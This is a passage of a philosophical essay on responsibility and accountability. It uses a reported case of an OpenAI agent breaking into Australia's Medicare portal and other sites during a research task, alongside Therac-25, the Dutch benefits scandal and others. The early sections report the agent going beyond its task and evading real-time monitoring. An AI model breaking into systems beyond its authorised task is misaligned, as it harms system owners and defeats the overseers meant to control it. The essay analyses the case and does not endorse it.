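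The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information, and the data the agent took has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data in at least five Australian government websites.

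In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, commented publicly on that case on 24 July, five weeks after the Medicare breach. At that point the agency did not know about the Medicare breach, and OpenAI says it didn't either.

OpenAI then reviewed the records of billions of earlier test and training runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but the company waited until 10 September to report it. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the national cyber security centre heard about it that day, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian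 Medicare Portal*. Prime Minister Albanese's office heard on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI apologised for the breaches and for its response to them in a post titled *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026). It intended to "take accountability for the situation" partly by working with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents. That work is useful, but it is different from answering for breaches that have already happened.

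OpenAI did that more directly eight days later. A parliamentary inquiry into AI had called its chief executive, Sam Altman, to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). Altman declined, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney instead (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon told MPs that the company had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned it is better to notify people even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

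Kwon's reason for the delay is weak. OpenAI was warning about its own agent and a flaw in someone else's server, so it had less reason to wait until it was sure than a company accusing somebody else would. Services Australia took only five days to confirm the flaw after getting the email, and it could have started in August if OpenAI had warned it then.

### The responsibility gap

It is harder to say who was to blame for the breach itself. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the difficulty in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

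1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has picked up from experience, so its makers and operators cannot predict or control it well enough.
3. So there are things such a machine does for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame people for what they could not control. Societies could give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ways of assigning it cannot close.

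The second step is questionable because predicting a particular act is different from foreseeing a kind of danger. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open can't predict where the tiger will go or whom it will meet, but we still blame him. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the agent would break into a Medicare portal at four in the morning. But people at the company decided to run it without the usual safeguards, with access to the real internet, and without monitoring that would have caught the breach. Each of those decisions could be the kind of fault that Feinberg's conditions require.

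Whether they were faults depends on what OpenAI knew in June and what careful developers were doing at the time. Kwon promised more monitoring during training, which suggests that more was possible, though precautions often look obvious only after an accident. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that if such a well-resourced laboratory couldn't see its own agent's behaviour in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. That could excuse OpenAI, because the task is hard, or count against it, because dedicated monitoring is a known remedy.

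Matthias could accept all this and still rightly insist that even a careful company's agent will sometimes do something terrible. But brakes also sometimes fail on well-maintained cars, and we call those failures accidents. Peter Königs asked in 2022 why such responsibility gaps should trouble us much.

Matthias's argument does not apply to the four-week delay, since people at OpenAI knew about the breach and no learning machine made them wait. Feinberg's conditions fit the delay less well, because they require the fault to lead to the harm, and the agent had already taken the files. The delay did leave a government server exposed to anyone else who found the same flaw, but there are no reports that anyone did. If the delay harmed nobody, then moral accountability, as Nissenbaum understood it, does not cover it, which seems too lenient. If your neighbour discovers that his son has broken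 the lock on your back door and waits a month to tell you, he owes you an explanation even if no burglar came, and Duff's broader idea of answerability covers him.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* (2025) that when AI causes harm, many people are usually responsible, and the difficulty is how to deal with so many. His argument fits the OpenAI case fairly well. Somebody chose the task, somebody removed or never added the safeguards, and somebody decided how closely to watch, so the case resembles Nissenbaum's problem of many hands more than one in which nobody had a hand. But on Kiener's view, each of these people is responsible only if they had some reason to expect trouble, and outsiders don't know whether they did.

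In *What Responsibility Gaps Are and What They Should Be* (2025), Herman Veluwenkamp separates epistemic responsibility gaps from normative ones. The Australian case looks epistemic. Several people may well be to blame, but OpenAI has not publicly identified who made the decisions, so nobody outside the company can tell who is responsible.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes facing a demand for reasons from being blameworthy, which also limits what Matthias's argument can show. Even if nobody was to blame for the breach, somebody might still have to explain it. Kiener suggested in 2022 that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system has caused by taking responsibility for it afterwards, much as people can give permission by saying so. Kwon's apology could be an example. But a company that can choose to take on this duty can presumably also decline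 it, which is bad for the people it has wronged.

In November, Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to explore creating a new offence. It would apply when an AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone predicted what the model did. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposal bases fault on whether the company took adequate precautions, as Matthias's critics also do, but a court would still have to decide which steps were reasonable for such a new technology.

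### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that writers have treated several problems as one. They distinguish:

- **A culpability gap**, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- **A moral accountability gap**, in which the people involved are less able to understand and explain to others what they and their systems did.
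- **A public accountability gap**, in which citizens cannot get an explanation of decisions from public bodies.
- **An active responsibility gap**, in which people who build or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

(Their "moral accountability" is close to what Duff calls answerability.)

They separate the gaps because each has its own causes and involves a different loss. A law that always makes someone pay might satisfy victims but wouldn't help an engineer explain what her system did. Engineers' perfect understanding of a system does little for citizens if nobody has to explain the system to them. The two philosophers therefore distrust both those who think the gap can never be closed and those who expect a single law or technical fix to close it.

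The breach shows some of these gaps much more clearly than others. No one has proven a culpability gap for the breach, and there was none for the delay. No human was operating the agent, so no operator could become a moral crumple zone. OpenAI could explain itself better than one might fear, because its records let it reconstruct what the agent had done. It is less clear that anyone can explain why the agent went as far as it did on an ordinary research task.

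OpenAI clearly fell short on active responsibility. Nobody there noticed the breach for almost two months, and then for four weeks nobody with the power to notify Australia thought it urgent enough to do so. Most of Kwon's promises addressed these failures. OpenAI would tell affected parties immediately, monitor training more closely and review its agents' testing back to November 2025.

Public accountability failed too, although the idea originally concerned public bodies and OpenAI is a private company. Until September, Australians could not have got an explanation from anyone, because their government knew no more than they did. After that, the government also owed them an explanation for its own conduct. It released the emails and texts only after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. They showed that its agencies had taken nine days to tell the prime minister's office, and that staff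 worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

### Whether the agent could answer for itself

If the agent broke into the portal, perhaps it should answer for the breach. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a machine can be morally accountable without being morally responsible. On their view, a machine can be the source of a bad action without having intentions or feelings, and people can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

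Bovens speaks of people and organisations, but much of his definition could apply to software. An agent can explain its conduct, take questions about it and be changed as a result. *Designing for Accountable Agents* treats account-giving as something engineers might build into agents that work with each other and with people.

Robert Sparrow objects in *Killer Robots* (2007) that we can hold someone responsible only if we could punish them, and that a machine cannot suffer. On this view, retraining an agent is no more a punishment than recalling a car. Those who would hold an agent responsible can reply that companies can't suffer either, yet hardly anyone concludes that AECL had nothing to answer for. But a company consists of people who can be ashamed, lose their jobs and behave differently next time. Whether an AI system could ever have comparable stakes is an open question, and Sparrow's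 objection would weaken if one did.

A more practical worry is that an AI system's explanation of its own behaviour may be fluent but wrong. A forum would have to check it against records held by the developer. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant also warned in 2017 that giving machines legal personality could help the people behind them escape liability. That would give legal backing to blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum thought a bad habit.

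For now, the agent's account could serve as evidence, like a flight recorder's data, but it could not replace an account from OpenAI, because the agent did not decide how closely it would be monitored or when to tell Australia.

### What a forum has to be told

The inquiry in Sydney did not need to settle any of this before it questioned Kwon. He had to explain the delay, MPs judged his explanation in public, and the company suffered very bad publicity. That meets most of Bovens's definition of accountability without a finding of blame. The inquiry's weakness was that it depended on OpenAI to turn up, and Altman did not attend.

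Before 10 September it was worse off, because it didn't know there was anything to ask. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, came close to asking by chance. After the Hugging Face incident, they wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). Hager had at least received a false answer about the Therac-25 that he could later compare with the facts.

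It is hard to find a law that required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. Many Australian organisations must report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but the agent apparently took no personal information, and OpenAI was the intruder, not the holder. Fortune reported that no US legislation required the company to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Fortune gives the deadline as 15 days, or two for the worst incidents. That duty probably didn't cover this breach, which involved an unreleased model and did little damage. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report to Brussels, not to Australia. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about another incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, but wouldn't say when, so the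 public can't tell whether the report was on time.

A duty to notify also depends on records. OpenAI discovered the breach only because it had kept logs of its agents' actions, and in the autumn it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search them. If it had deleted the logs after a month, it could have truthfully said in August that it knew of no breach in Australia. A law that requires companies to report only what they find gives them a reason not to look, so it also needs to require them to keep and search records. The AI Act has logging rules for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them, and they were not written for a developer's internal experiments.

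The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the Australian review, and its *Terms of Reference* cover what AI companies should have to report and whether existing offences are adequate. The government has published the recommendations but not the report behind them, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

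Two of the recommendations are in tension. One is that officials consider protecting companies that disclose incidents, for the same reason that US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits. The other is that they consider criminal penalties, which would give a company's staff more to fear from disclosing. Both could work if companies were protected for reporting an incident and penalized for failing to report one, much as the South African amnesty rewarded disclosure and left liars open to prosecution. It would still be unclear how far prosecutors could use a company's report to prove that it had been careless in the first place.

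OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and it remains unclear whether the company broke any Australian law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations create no new duty to report and set no starting date. The government intends to introduce its legislation in 2027. Until such a law is in force, a company that finds a similar breach may still be free to decide when to tell Australia.

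## Who counts as an accountable actor and who belongs to the forum

In most of the seven cases, being to blame did not coincide with having to answer. OpenAI had to explain itself in Sydney although nobody had established who was to blame for the breach. The people at Uber who removed the second operator never had to explain their decision in public.

| Case | Who was to blame | Who had to answer | Who suffered harm | Who could demand answers | What could follow |
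|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George's affairs | George | George, if Martha asked | Martha | Martha, and perhaps her sister on her behalf | Anger, an apology, the end of the marriage |
| Therac-25 | AECL and some of its managers, perhaps the programmer | AECL, mostly about the machine | Six patients | Regulators, and lawyers in the lawsuits | Orders to repair or stop using the machine, damages |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The tax authority, and to varying degrees ministers, MPs and judges | First the parents, later ministers and the state | Parents and children | First the tax authority, later MPs, courts and parents | Debts for parents; resignations and compensation from the state |
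| Uber crash | Vasquez, and Uber or its managers | Vasquez in court, Uber to the NTSB | Herzberg and her family | The NTSB and prosecutors; the family, if they sued | Criminal charges, damages, bad publicity |
| Credit refusal | Possibly nobody | D&B | CK, who did not get her contract | CK, the regulator and the courts | Orders to explain, fines, compensation |
| South African amnesty | Williamson, Raven and probably their superiors | Those who applied for amnesty | The dead and their families | The Amnesty Committee, and families at the hearings | Amnesty, or the risk of prosecution and lawsuits |
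| Medicare breach | OpenAI for the delay; unsettled for the breach | OpenAI, through Kwon | The Australian government, slightly | A parliamentary inquiry, once it knew | Bad publicity, new laws |

Only George appears alone in both of the first two columns. Cooper and colleagues' two claims are about who ought to answer and who ought to be able to ask, so the mismatches elsewhere don't refute them.

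### Blameworthy people who perhaps should not have to answer

The claim about actors is that being to blame for harm is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor. Cooper and colleagues say there may be no moral need to hold a person accountable for harm done in self-defence, but that is an exception to a different claim, that *causing* harm is enough. A woman who breaks a mugger's arm to get away from him has done nothing faulty, so on Feinberg's analysis she isn't to blame. She may still have to tell the police what happened, and she can answer that she was defending herself. If she finds the mugger a week later and breaks his other arm, she is to blame, and it seems right that she should answer for it, even to him.

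Legal immunity is more of a problem. A diplomat who drives drunk and injures a cyclist is plainly to blame, but the courts of the country where he works generally can't try him. His immunity protects him from one forum only, since his own government can waive it, try him or dismiss him. Judges are harder to fit in. In many countries a person who loses a case through a judge's carelessness can't sue the judge, because judges who feared lawsuits would be less independent. The loser can appeal, but the higher court will examine the decision and seldom ask the judge to defend himself. So the judge is to blame, and there is a good reason not to let his victim summon him. (Williamson's amnesty is not an exception of this kind, because he got it only by answering.)

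Diplomats and judges are rare enough that "almost always" allows for them as exceptions, but private wrongs are very common. People break promises to their friends, read their children's diaries and lie about why they were late. Nobody wants an institution to police these wrongs, since it would have to pry into everyone's life and would probably do more damage than the wrongs themselves. So the claim is false if an accountable actor is someone who must answer to an institution, because blame is then usually not enough.

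If a forum can consist of one person with a grievance, then when George wrongs Martha, he counts as an accountable actor because he has to answer to her. But a definition this broad adds little to the idea that people who wrong others usually owe somebody an answer, so it is not much help to anyone designing an institution.

For that purpose it is better to say, as Cooper and colleagues do just before the two claims, that the blameworthy are "contenders". Blame is then always a reason to make someone answer, but privacy, the independence of judges or the triviality of the fault may outweigh it. Triviality matters a good deal in machine learning, where developers build on other people's free software and models and the number of contributors may be indefinite. A volunteer who left a small mistake in a program that thousands of companies use may be slightly to blame for a great many harms,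 but it would be absurd to make him answer for every one.

### People who answer without being to blame

Holding an office is often enough to make someone accountable, and nobody in the debate claims that the person must also be to blame. Dutch ministers who had never dealt with childcare allowance resigned along with those who had, and Kwon answered for OpenAI as its chief strategy officer, whatever his own part had been.

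People also have to answer because of what they know, but knowledge alone only makes someone a witness. On Bovens's definition, an actor explains its own conduct. The Tyler operator could explain what she had typed, and D&B had to explain CK's score because nobody else knew how the company had produced it. Hager briefly knew more about Malfunction 54 than anyone at AECL, but he was telling AECL about its machine rather than explaining anything he had done.

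Cooper and colleagues also include people with deep pockets. The law does sometimes choose defendants for reasons unrelated to fault. Guttel, Harel and Lavie (2018) point out in *Torts for Nonvictims* that a defendant can be liable merely as the "cheapest cost avoider", the person who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. But someone who only has to pay need not explain anything, as Uber's settlement illustrates. The ability to pay is a reason to make someone liable, but it leads to an explanation only if the payer wants to know where the money went.

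### Victims who cannot ask, or would rather not

One view is that being harmed by blameworthy action is almost always enough to give a person a place in the forum, with the power to demand explanations, though many victims could never use that power.

Ruth First and Elaine Herzberg died, so neither could ask for an explanation. Cooper and colleagues allow representatives to act for victims. Relatives usually take this role, but they have also been wronged themselves. Herzberg's husband and daughter were entitled to settle their own claim, but it is less clear that they could give up an explanation of why she died on her behalf. When someone dies without a family, a coroner or a prosecutor needs to ask instead.

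Small children can't demand explanations either, though most will be able to one day. The Dutch children whom the authorities took into care may want to ask about it as adults, which is a good reason to keep the files. Until then a parent would normally ask on their behalf, but sometimes the parent is the wrongdoer. *Torts for Nonvictims*, by Guttel and colleagues, proposes letting other people sue in such cases. It suggests that money could motivate doctors, therapists, psychologists and teachers to stand up for abused children. The right to sue would go to whoever could seek compensation most cheaply, whether or not that is the victim.

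The patient in Yakima with the striped burn did not know that a machine had overdosed her, and until September the Australian government did not know that anyone had broken into its portal. People cannot use a right to demand an explanation if they don't know there is anything to explain. For them, the claim about victims makes sense only if the actor also has a duty to tell them what happened without being asked.

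Other victims know what happened and would rather not take part. A place in the forum is a right, so they may decline it, like the Dutch parents who no longer wanted their fuller files. It is harder to say whether one victim's refusal should stop everyone else. If Martha never wants to hear about the affairs again, her sister should probably drop the subject. But a patient's wish to forget a radiation burn should not stop a regulator from asking about the machine, because other patients will be treated with it. Private lawsuits fall somewhere between these two cases. Guttel and colleagues think nurses and other medical staff will often find it easier than the victim to bring a malpractice case. They may be right, but a patient could reasonably object if a nurse sued over an operation that the patient had kept secret from her own family.

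### Surrogates

On the standard model of accountability, people who know that a powerful actor has wronged them can't hold it to account if they are too weak to make it suffer any consequences. In *Accountability in an unequal world*, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein (2007) argues that inequality is unlikely to disappear soon, so we need a second-best form of accountability in the meantime. She proposes surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts in place of those who are too weak to do so themselves.

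*Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space* (Dania, 2021) sets out three points at which a surrogate can step in. It can negotiate the standards the actor must meet, find out whether the actor is meeting them, or impose consequences if the actor fails to. Dania describes Nicaraguan garment workers who had no power over the American brands they sewed for. In 1997, campaigners gathered evidence of conditions in the factories, and an American television programme broadcast it. Several large companies, including Nike and Reebok, then admitted responsibility.

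In one of Rubenstein's examples, a World Bank project has harmed Chinese peasants. Charities, acting as surrogates, can penalise the Bank for failing to protect or compensate the peasants, but the peasants can't penalise the charities. In *Accountability in transnational relations*, Koenig-Archibugi (2010) calls this a crucial feature of the model. An MP who asks bad questions may lose her seat, but the peasants have no similar sanction against a charity. Rubenstein would therefore judge a surrogate by how closely it matches what the people it stands in for would have done, including the standards they would have pressed for and the information they would have sought.

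The hospitals that used the Therac-25 were surrogates in this sense when they pressed AECL for its source code, which no patient was in a position to do. They acted partly for their patients and partly for themselves, since they had bought the machine. Koenig-Archibugi thinks such mixed motives make Rubenstein's distinction hard to apply in practice, because political actors so often claim to act for others and it is difficult to tell which claims are genuine. Rubenstein's test avoids some of this difficulty, because whatever the hospitals' motives, they wanted an independent check on the turntable, and the patients surely would have wanted one too.

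But surrogates can also do harm. A 2010 US law requires companies to show that their minerals either did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or did not contribute to the conflict there. Two advocacy groups, the American ENOUGH and the British Global Witness, helped write this requirement. Many academics and activists, some of them Congolese, warned that mining companies would leave and put tens of thousands of miners out of work. In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), Rubenstein says this seems largely to have happened, though ENOUGH disagrees. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2013) describe a similar problem with labour standards, where consumers and activists hold decision makers to account on workers' behalf, but the workers do not always welcome the result.

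Rubenstein thinks there is little force in the complaint that the two groups represented the miners badly, because most such groups deny that they represent anyone. In one survey, fewer than a tenth claimed to speak for people or organisations in the global South. She argues that they hold something like the power of a government, and that the main question is whether they misuse it. That seems right for any forum that includes advocacy groups, since a body that can make others answer has power of its own, and somebody ought to be able to question how it uses that power.

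### Those who gave the power and those who live with it

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005), the source of Lechterman's World Bank example, distinguishes two models of who may hold the powerful to account. The delegation model gives this right to those who entrusted them with power, while the participation model gives it to those affected by their actions, such as the Chinese peasants in the World Bank example.

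The Bank's member governments created it and pay for it, so on the delegation model it should answer to them. On this model, it is right that a senior official who badly antagonises the American government has to resign. On the participation model, the Bank should answer to poor people in the countries where it works. Within a democracy nobody has to choose between the models, because the voters both give the government its power and live with the results.

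The models lead to different conclusions about some of the seven cases. D&B worked for the phone operator, so under the delegation model it owed CK nothing. Australians had delegated nothing to OpenAI, so they had no claim on it under that model either. Grant and Keohane warn against this way of thinking because many powerful bodies, including multinational companies, never got their power from representatives of the people they affect.

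The participation model has the opposite fault of letting in too many people. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected by a decision entitled people to help make it, everyone who buys petrol could take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Within a country, it is fairly easy to say who may take part, namely those who must obey its laws. The world as a whole has no such public, and Grant and Keohane think some political structure would first have to define who could take part and on what issues.

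Political theorists have a stricter version, the all-affected principle. In *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*, Rubenstein (2024) states it as the view that all and only those whom a decision *significantly* affects should have a say in it. This would exclude most motorists but include a haulier who goes bankrupt when the price of diesel doubles.

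The difficulty is smaller for accountability than for voting, because people can have a right to hear the reasons for a decision without having a right to take part in it. CK won a right to an explanation without getting any say in how D&B scores people. The claim about victims also has a boundary that the participation model lacks, since it covers only people whom someone has wronged. If OPEC did nothing wrong in raising the price, the haulier has suffered bad luck and has no grievance.

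### Sixty people or a thousand

The boundary is less sharp when the fault is exposing people to a risk. If 1,000 people take the skin cancer test that Cooper and colleagues imagine, and it is right 94 per cent of the time, as promised, it misclassifies 60 of them. Some of the 60 are healthy and get a false alarm, while the others have cancer and are falsely reassured.

Suppose first that nobody could have built a better test and that everyone who took it knew its limits. Then nobody has wronged the 60, even though the result is terrible for some of them, so they have no place in the forum as victims. They might still have a place for the same reason as CK, which is that the result affects them.

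Now suppose the developers carelessly trained the system on too few pictures of dark skin. Of the 1,000 people, 250 have dark skin, and the test misclassifies 30 of them, or 12 per cent. It also misclassifies 30 of the other 750, or 4 per cent, so its overall accuracy is still 94 per cent. With proper training, the error rate among the 250 would also have been 4 per cent, or 10 people. The developers' carelessness therefore accounts for 20 of the 60 errors.

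However, nobody can tell which 20 of the 30 dark-skinned people the test got wrong were harmed by the developers' fault. Each can say only that there is about a two-in-three chance that the fault explains their wrong result. If the forum admitted only those who could prove that the fault had harmed them, it would probably admit nobody, even though 20 of them had been harmed, so the sensible course is to admit all 30.

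The developers carelessly tripled the risk for all 250 people with dark skin, including the 220 whose results were correct. Those 220 seem to be owed an explanation, much as a drunk driver who misses you by an inch owes you one. The claim about victims does not cover them, because it requires harm. Cooper and colleagues find it difficult to say whether a developer owes an account to a whole population whose risk it has raised or only to the person who comes to harm. Elsewhere, though, they include people "placed in harm's way through heightened risk" among the possible members of a forum.

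The 220 would probably need help to make themselves heard. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 real disputes over AI systems. When a system tangibly harmed identifiable people, they usually complained or sued. Public-interest groups supported them and also acted for whole populations when the harm was diffuse or hard to attribute to anyone in particular.

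A forum based on fault would therefore include 250 people, not 60 or 1,000. But a practical argument for starting with all 1,000 is that people whose cancer the test missed do not know it. If the developers had to answer only to those they had harmed, the people in most danger would find out last. Writing to 1,000 people to reach 60 is not expensive. All 1,000 could then ask how often the test fails for people like them, and those with wrong results could also ask about their own cases and seek treatment or compensation.

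### Which comes first

In the example, it was given that the developers had been careless. In real life, somebody has to find this out by questioning them, and that already requires a forum and an actor. If people could join either side only after an inquiry had shown who had wronged whom, no inquiry could begin.

The obvious solution is to admit people on a credible allegation and correct the list later, as courts do. To be heard, a woman who sues her surgeon only has to allege facts that would amount to a wrong if true. She loses if the evidence doesn't support them. Similarly, Duff's driver owes you an explanation as soon as he has hit your car.

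It would help to set different thresholds for how credible an allegation must be, depending on what it is used to justify. Dutch officials required too little evidence before acting against parents, and later wrongly turned many victims away at the first check for compensation. Weak evidence can justify questioning someone but not taking their money. An actor provisionally on the list should therefore have to explain itself, but should face no consequences until the forum has heard the explanation.

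This is hard to arrange, because having to explain oneself in public is already unpleasant and can be ruinous. A doctor falsely accused by a patient may lose half his practice before a tribunal clears him. The tribunal could ask its first questions in private, but then the public could not know whether it had asked any.

Some mistakes about who belongs to the forum are also easier to correct than others. When someone is admitted by mistake, usually the worst result is that she hears an explanation nobody owed her. Compensation paid by mistake is much harder to put right, as Palmen's refusal to reassess everybody suggests. But a person wrongly turned away may never find out what happened to her. This suggests giving explanations freely at the start and being more careful with money, though such care can delay payment, as it has for the Dutch parents who are still waiting for compensation.

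Someone has to decide which allegations are credible, but a court or a regulator can do this without knowing who was to blame, because its authority comes from a law that existed before anything went wrong. The arrangement must therefore exist before fault is established. Whether the right people were called to answer depends on facts about fault that may take years to establish, so the moral conception can still provide grounds for correcting the list of those called, even though it could not have been used to draw up that list.

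The solution does depend on someone making the allegation. The people whose cancer the test missed can't accuse the developers of anything yet, so some inquiries have to start without an accuser, for example because a law requires developers to check and report their error rates.

### Two problems or one

Cooper and colleagues think the moral and relational conceptions of accountability solve different problems, and the problem of order supports their view. Working out who was at fault for something is a different task from getting anyone to talk about it, and a body can be good at one and bad at the other.

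But several moral philosophers, including Watson and Darwall, think moral accountability is a relation between people. O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014), in *Accountability and its Metaphors*, use this idea against Bovens. Following Adam Smith and Darwall, they argue that people learn to see their own conduct as others see it and answer to each other as equals long before any official asks them for a report. They call this everyday setting the agora, and think Bovens's forum depends on it. Unless people feel a forum deserves its authority, they will resist its demands or comply only formally, as when staff meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose.

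O'Kelly and Dubnick also suspect that people whom a forum calls unaccountable are often answering to somebody else. The Dutch tax officials fit this rather well. They ignored the cabinet's call for proportionality, but their managers had a yearly savings target to meet.

If moral accountability is already relational, the contrast between the problems of moral and relational accountability seems artificial. Cooper and colleagues move partway towards this view by suggesting that part of Bovens's conception could be derived from moral philosophy, though they don't attempt the derivation. If it can be done, relational accountability might turn out to be moral accountability with formal procedures.

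The derivation has limits, however, because each kind of accountability can exist without the other. The patient in Yakima had a strong moral claim to an answer from AECL but no arrangement through which to get one. The Dutch mother had done no wrong, but she was in an arrangement that required her to answer anyway. The two kinds of accountability must therefore be different, even if both are relations between people.

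### Virtue and mechanism

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is a quality of officials and organisations that behave openly, fairly and responsively. The mechanism is the arrangement between an actor and a forum that he had defined in 2007. He thinks American writers are especially inclined to mean the virtue, and he cites Dubnick's count of bills before Congress. Between 2001 and 2006, 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term had "accountability" in the title, but most of them hardly used the word again.

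Moral accountability is a duty that follows from a particular fault, while the virtue is a settled way of behaving. A conscientious official who has never harmed anyone has the virtue but nothing to answer for. AECL had a great deal to answer for and showed very little of the virtue. Nissenbaum was describing the virtue when she wrote about people who step forward, since they honour their duty to answer without waiting for a forum to insist, and the mechanism is for people who do not.

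Bovens holds that the virtue and the mechanism need each other. He goes back to a dispute that began in the 1930s between the scholars Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich. Finer wanted arrangements to correct and punish officials, up to dismissal, while Friedrich relied on officials' own sense of responsibility. Bovens thinks both were right, and concludes that mechanisms are meaningless without a sense of virtue and that "there is no virtue without mechanisms". The second claim goes too far, at least for individuals. The engineer who skipped the check on the bridge could come forward even though no forum has power over her. The claim is more plausible for large organisations, where a conscientious employee with something to report needs somebody to report it to.

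### Forums without moral premises

Bovens thinks mechanisms need a sense of virtue because a forum can't assess conduct without standards. But those standards don't have to be good. A gangster who has to tell his boss where the money went fits every part of Bovens's definition, and he may face severe consequences. Williamson, too, presumably had to report to his superiors about the parcel bombs. *The Concept(s) of Accountability* (2016) cites one scholar who finds accountability in military dictatorships and absolute monarchies, and another, Jerry Mashaw, who describes a system in which officials answered to the monarch and the monarch answered to God.

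For Grant and Keohane, accountability also presupposes that people generally recognise the standards as legitimate and accept the authority of both parties. On this view, a state that forces its neighbour to back down is only using force, even if it says it is holding the neighbour accountable. This requirement would probably exclude the gangster's boss. It might not exclude Williamson's superiors, because people can recognise an authority that has no right to their obedience, as many white South Africans did.

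So a forum can exist, and work smoothly, without any sound moral basis. But law or agreement can make it legitimate, in the sense that people *ought* to answer to it, only given some modest moral premises. A builder has to answer to his customer because he signed a contract, but the contract gives him a reason to answer only if people ought to keep their agreements. A statute likewise gives people a reason to answer only if they ought to obey the legislature that passed it.

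The council may question its head of highways because he accepted the job, and CK may question D&B because its score affected her. Neither reason involves fault. Cooper and colleagues say that moral philosophy can explain why an arrangement is legitimate. That seems right, but the conception of accountability they take from Nissenbaum is about blame for harm, and blame is only one of the relevant moral considerations.

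The reason that entitles a forum to ask questions also limits what it may do with the answers. The Dutch tax authority could properly ask a mother for her childcare bills because the public was helping to pay them, but that did not entitle it to take back her whole allowance over a small shortfall.
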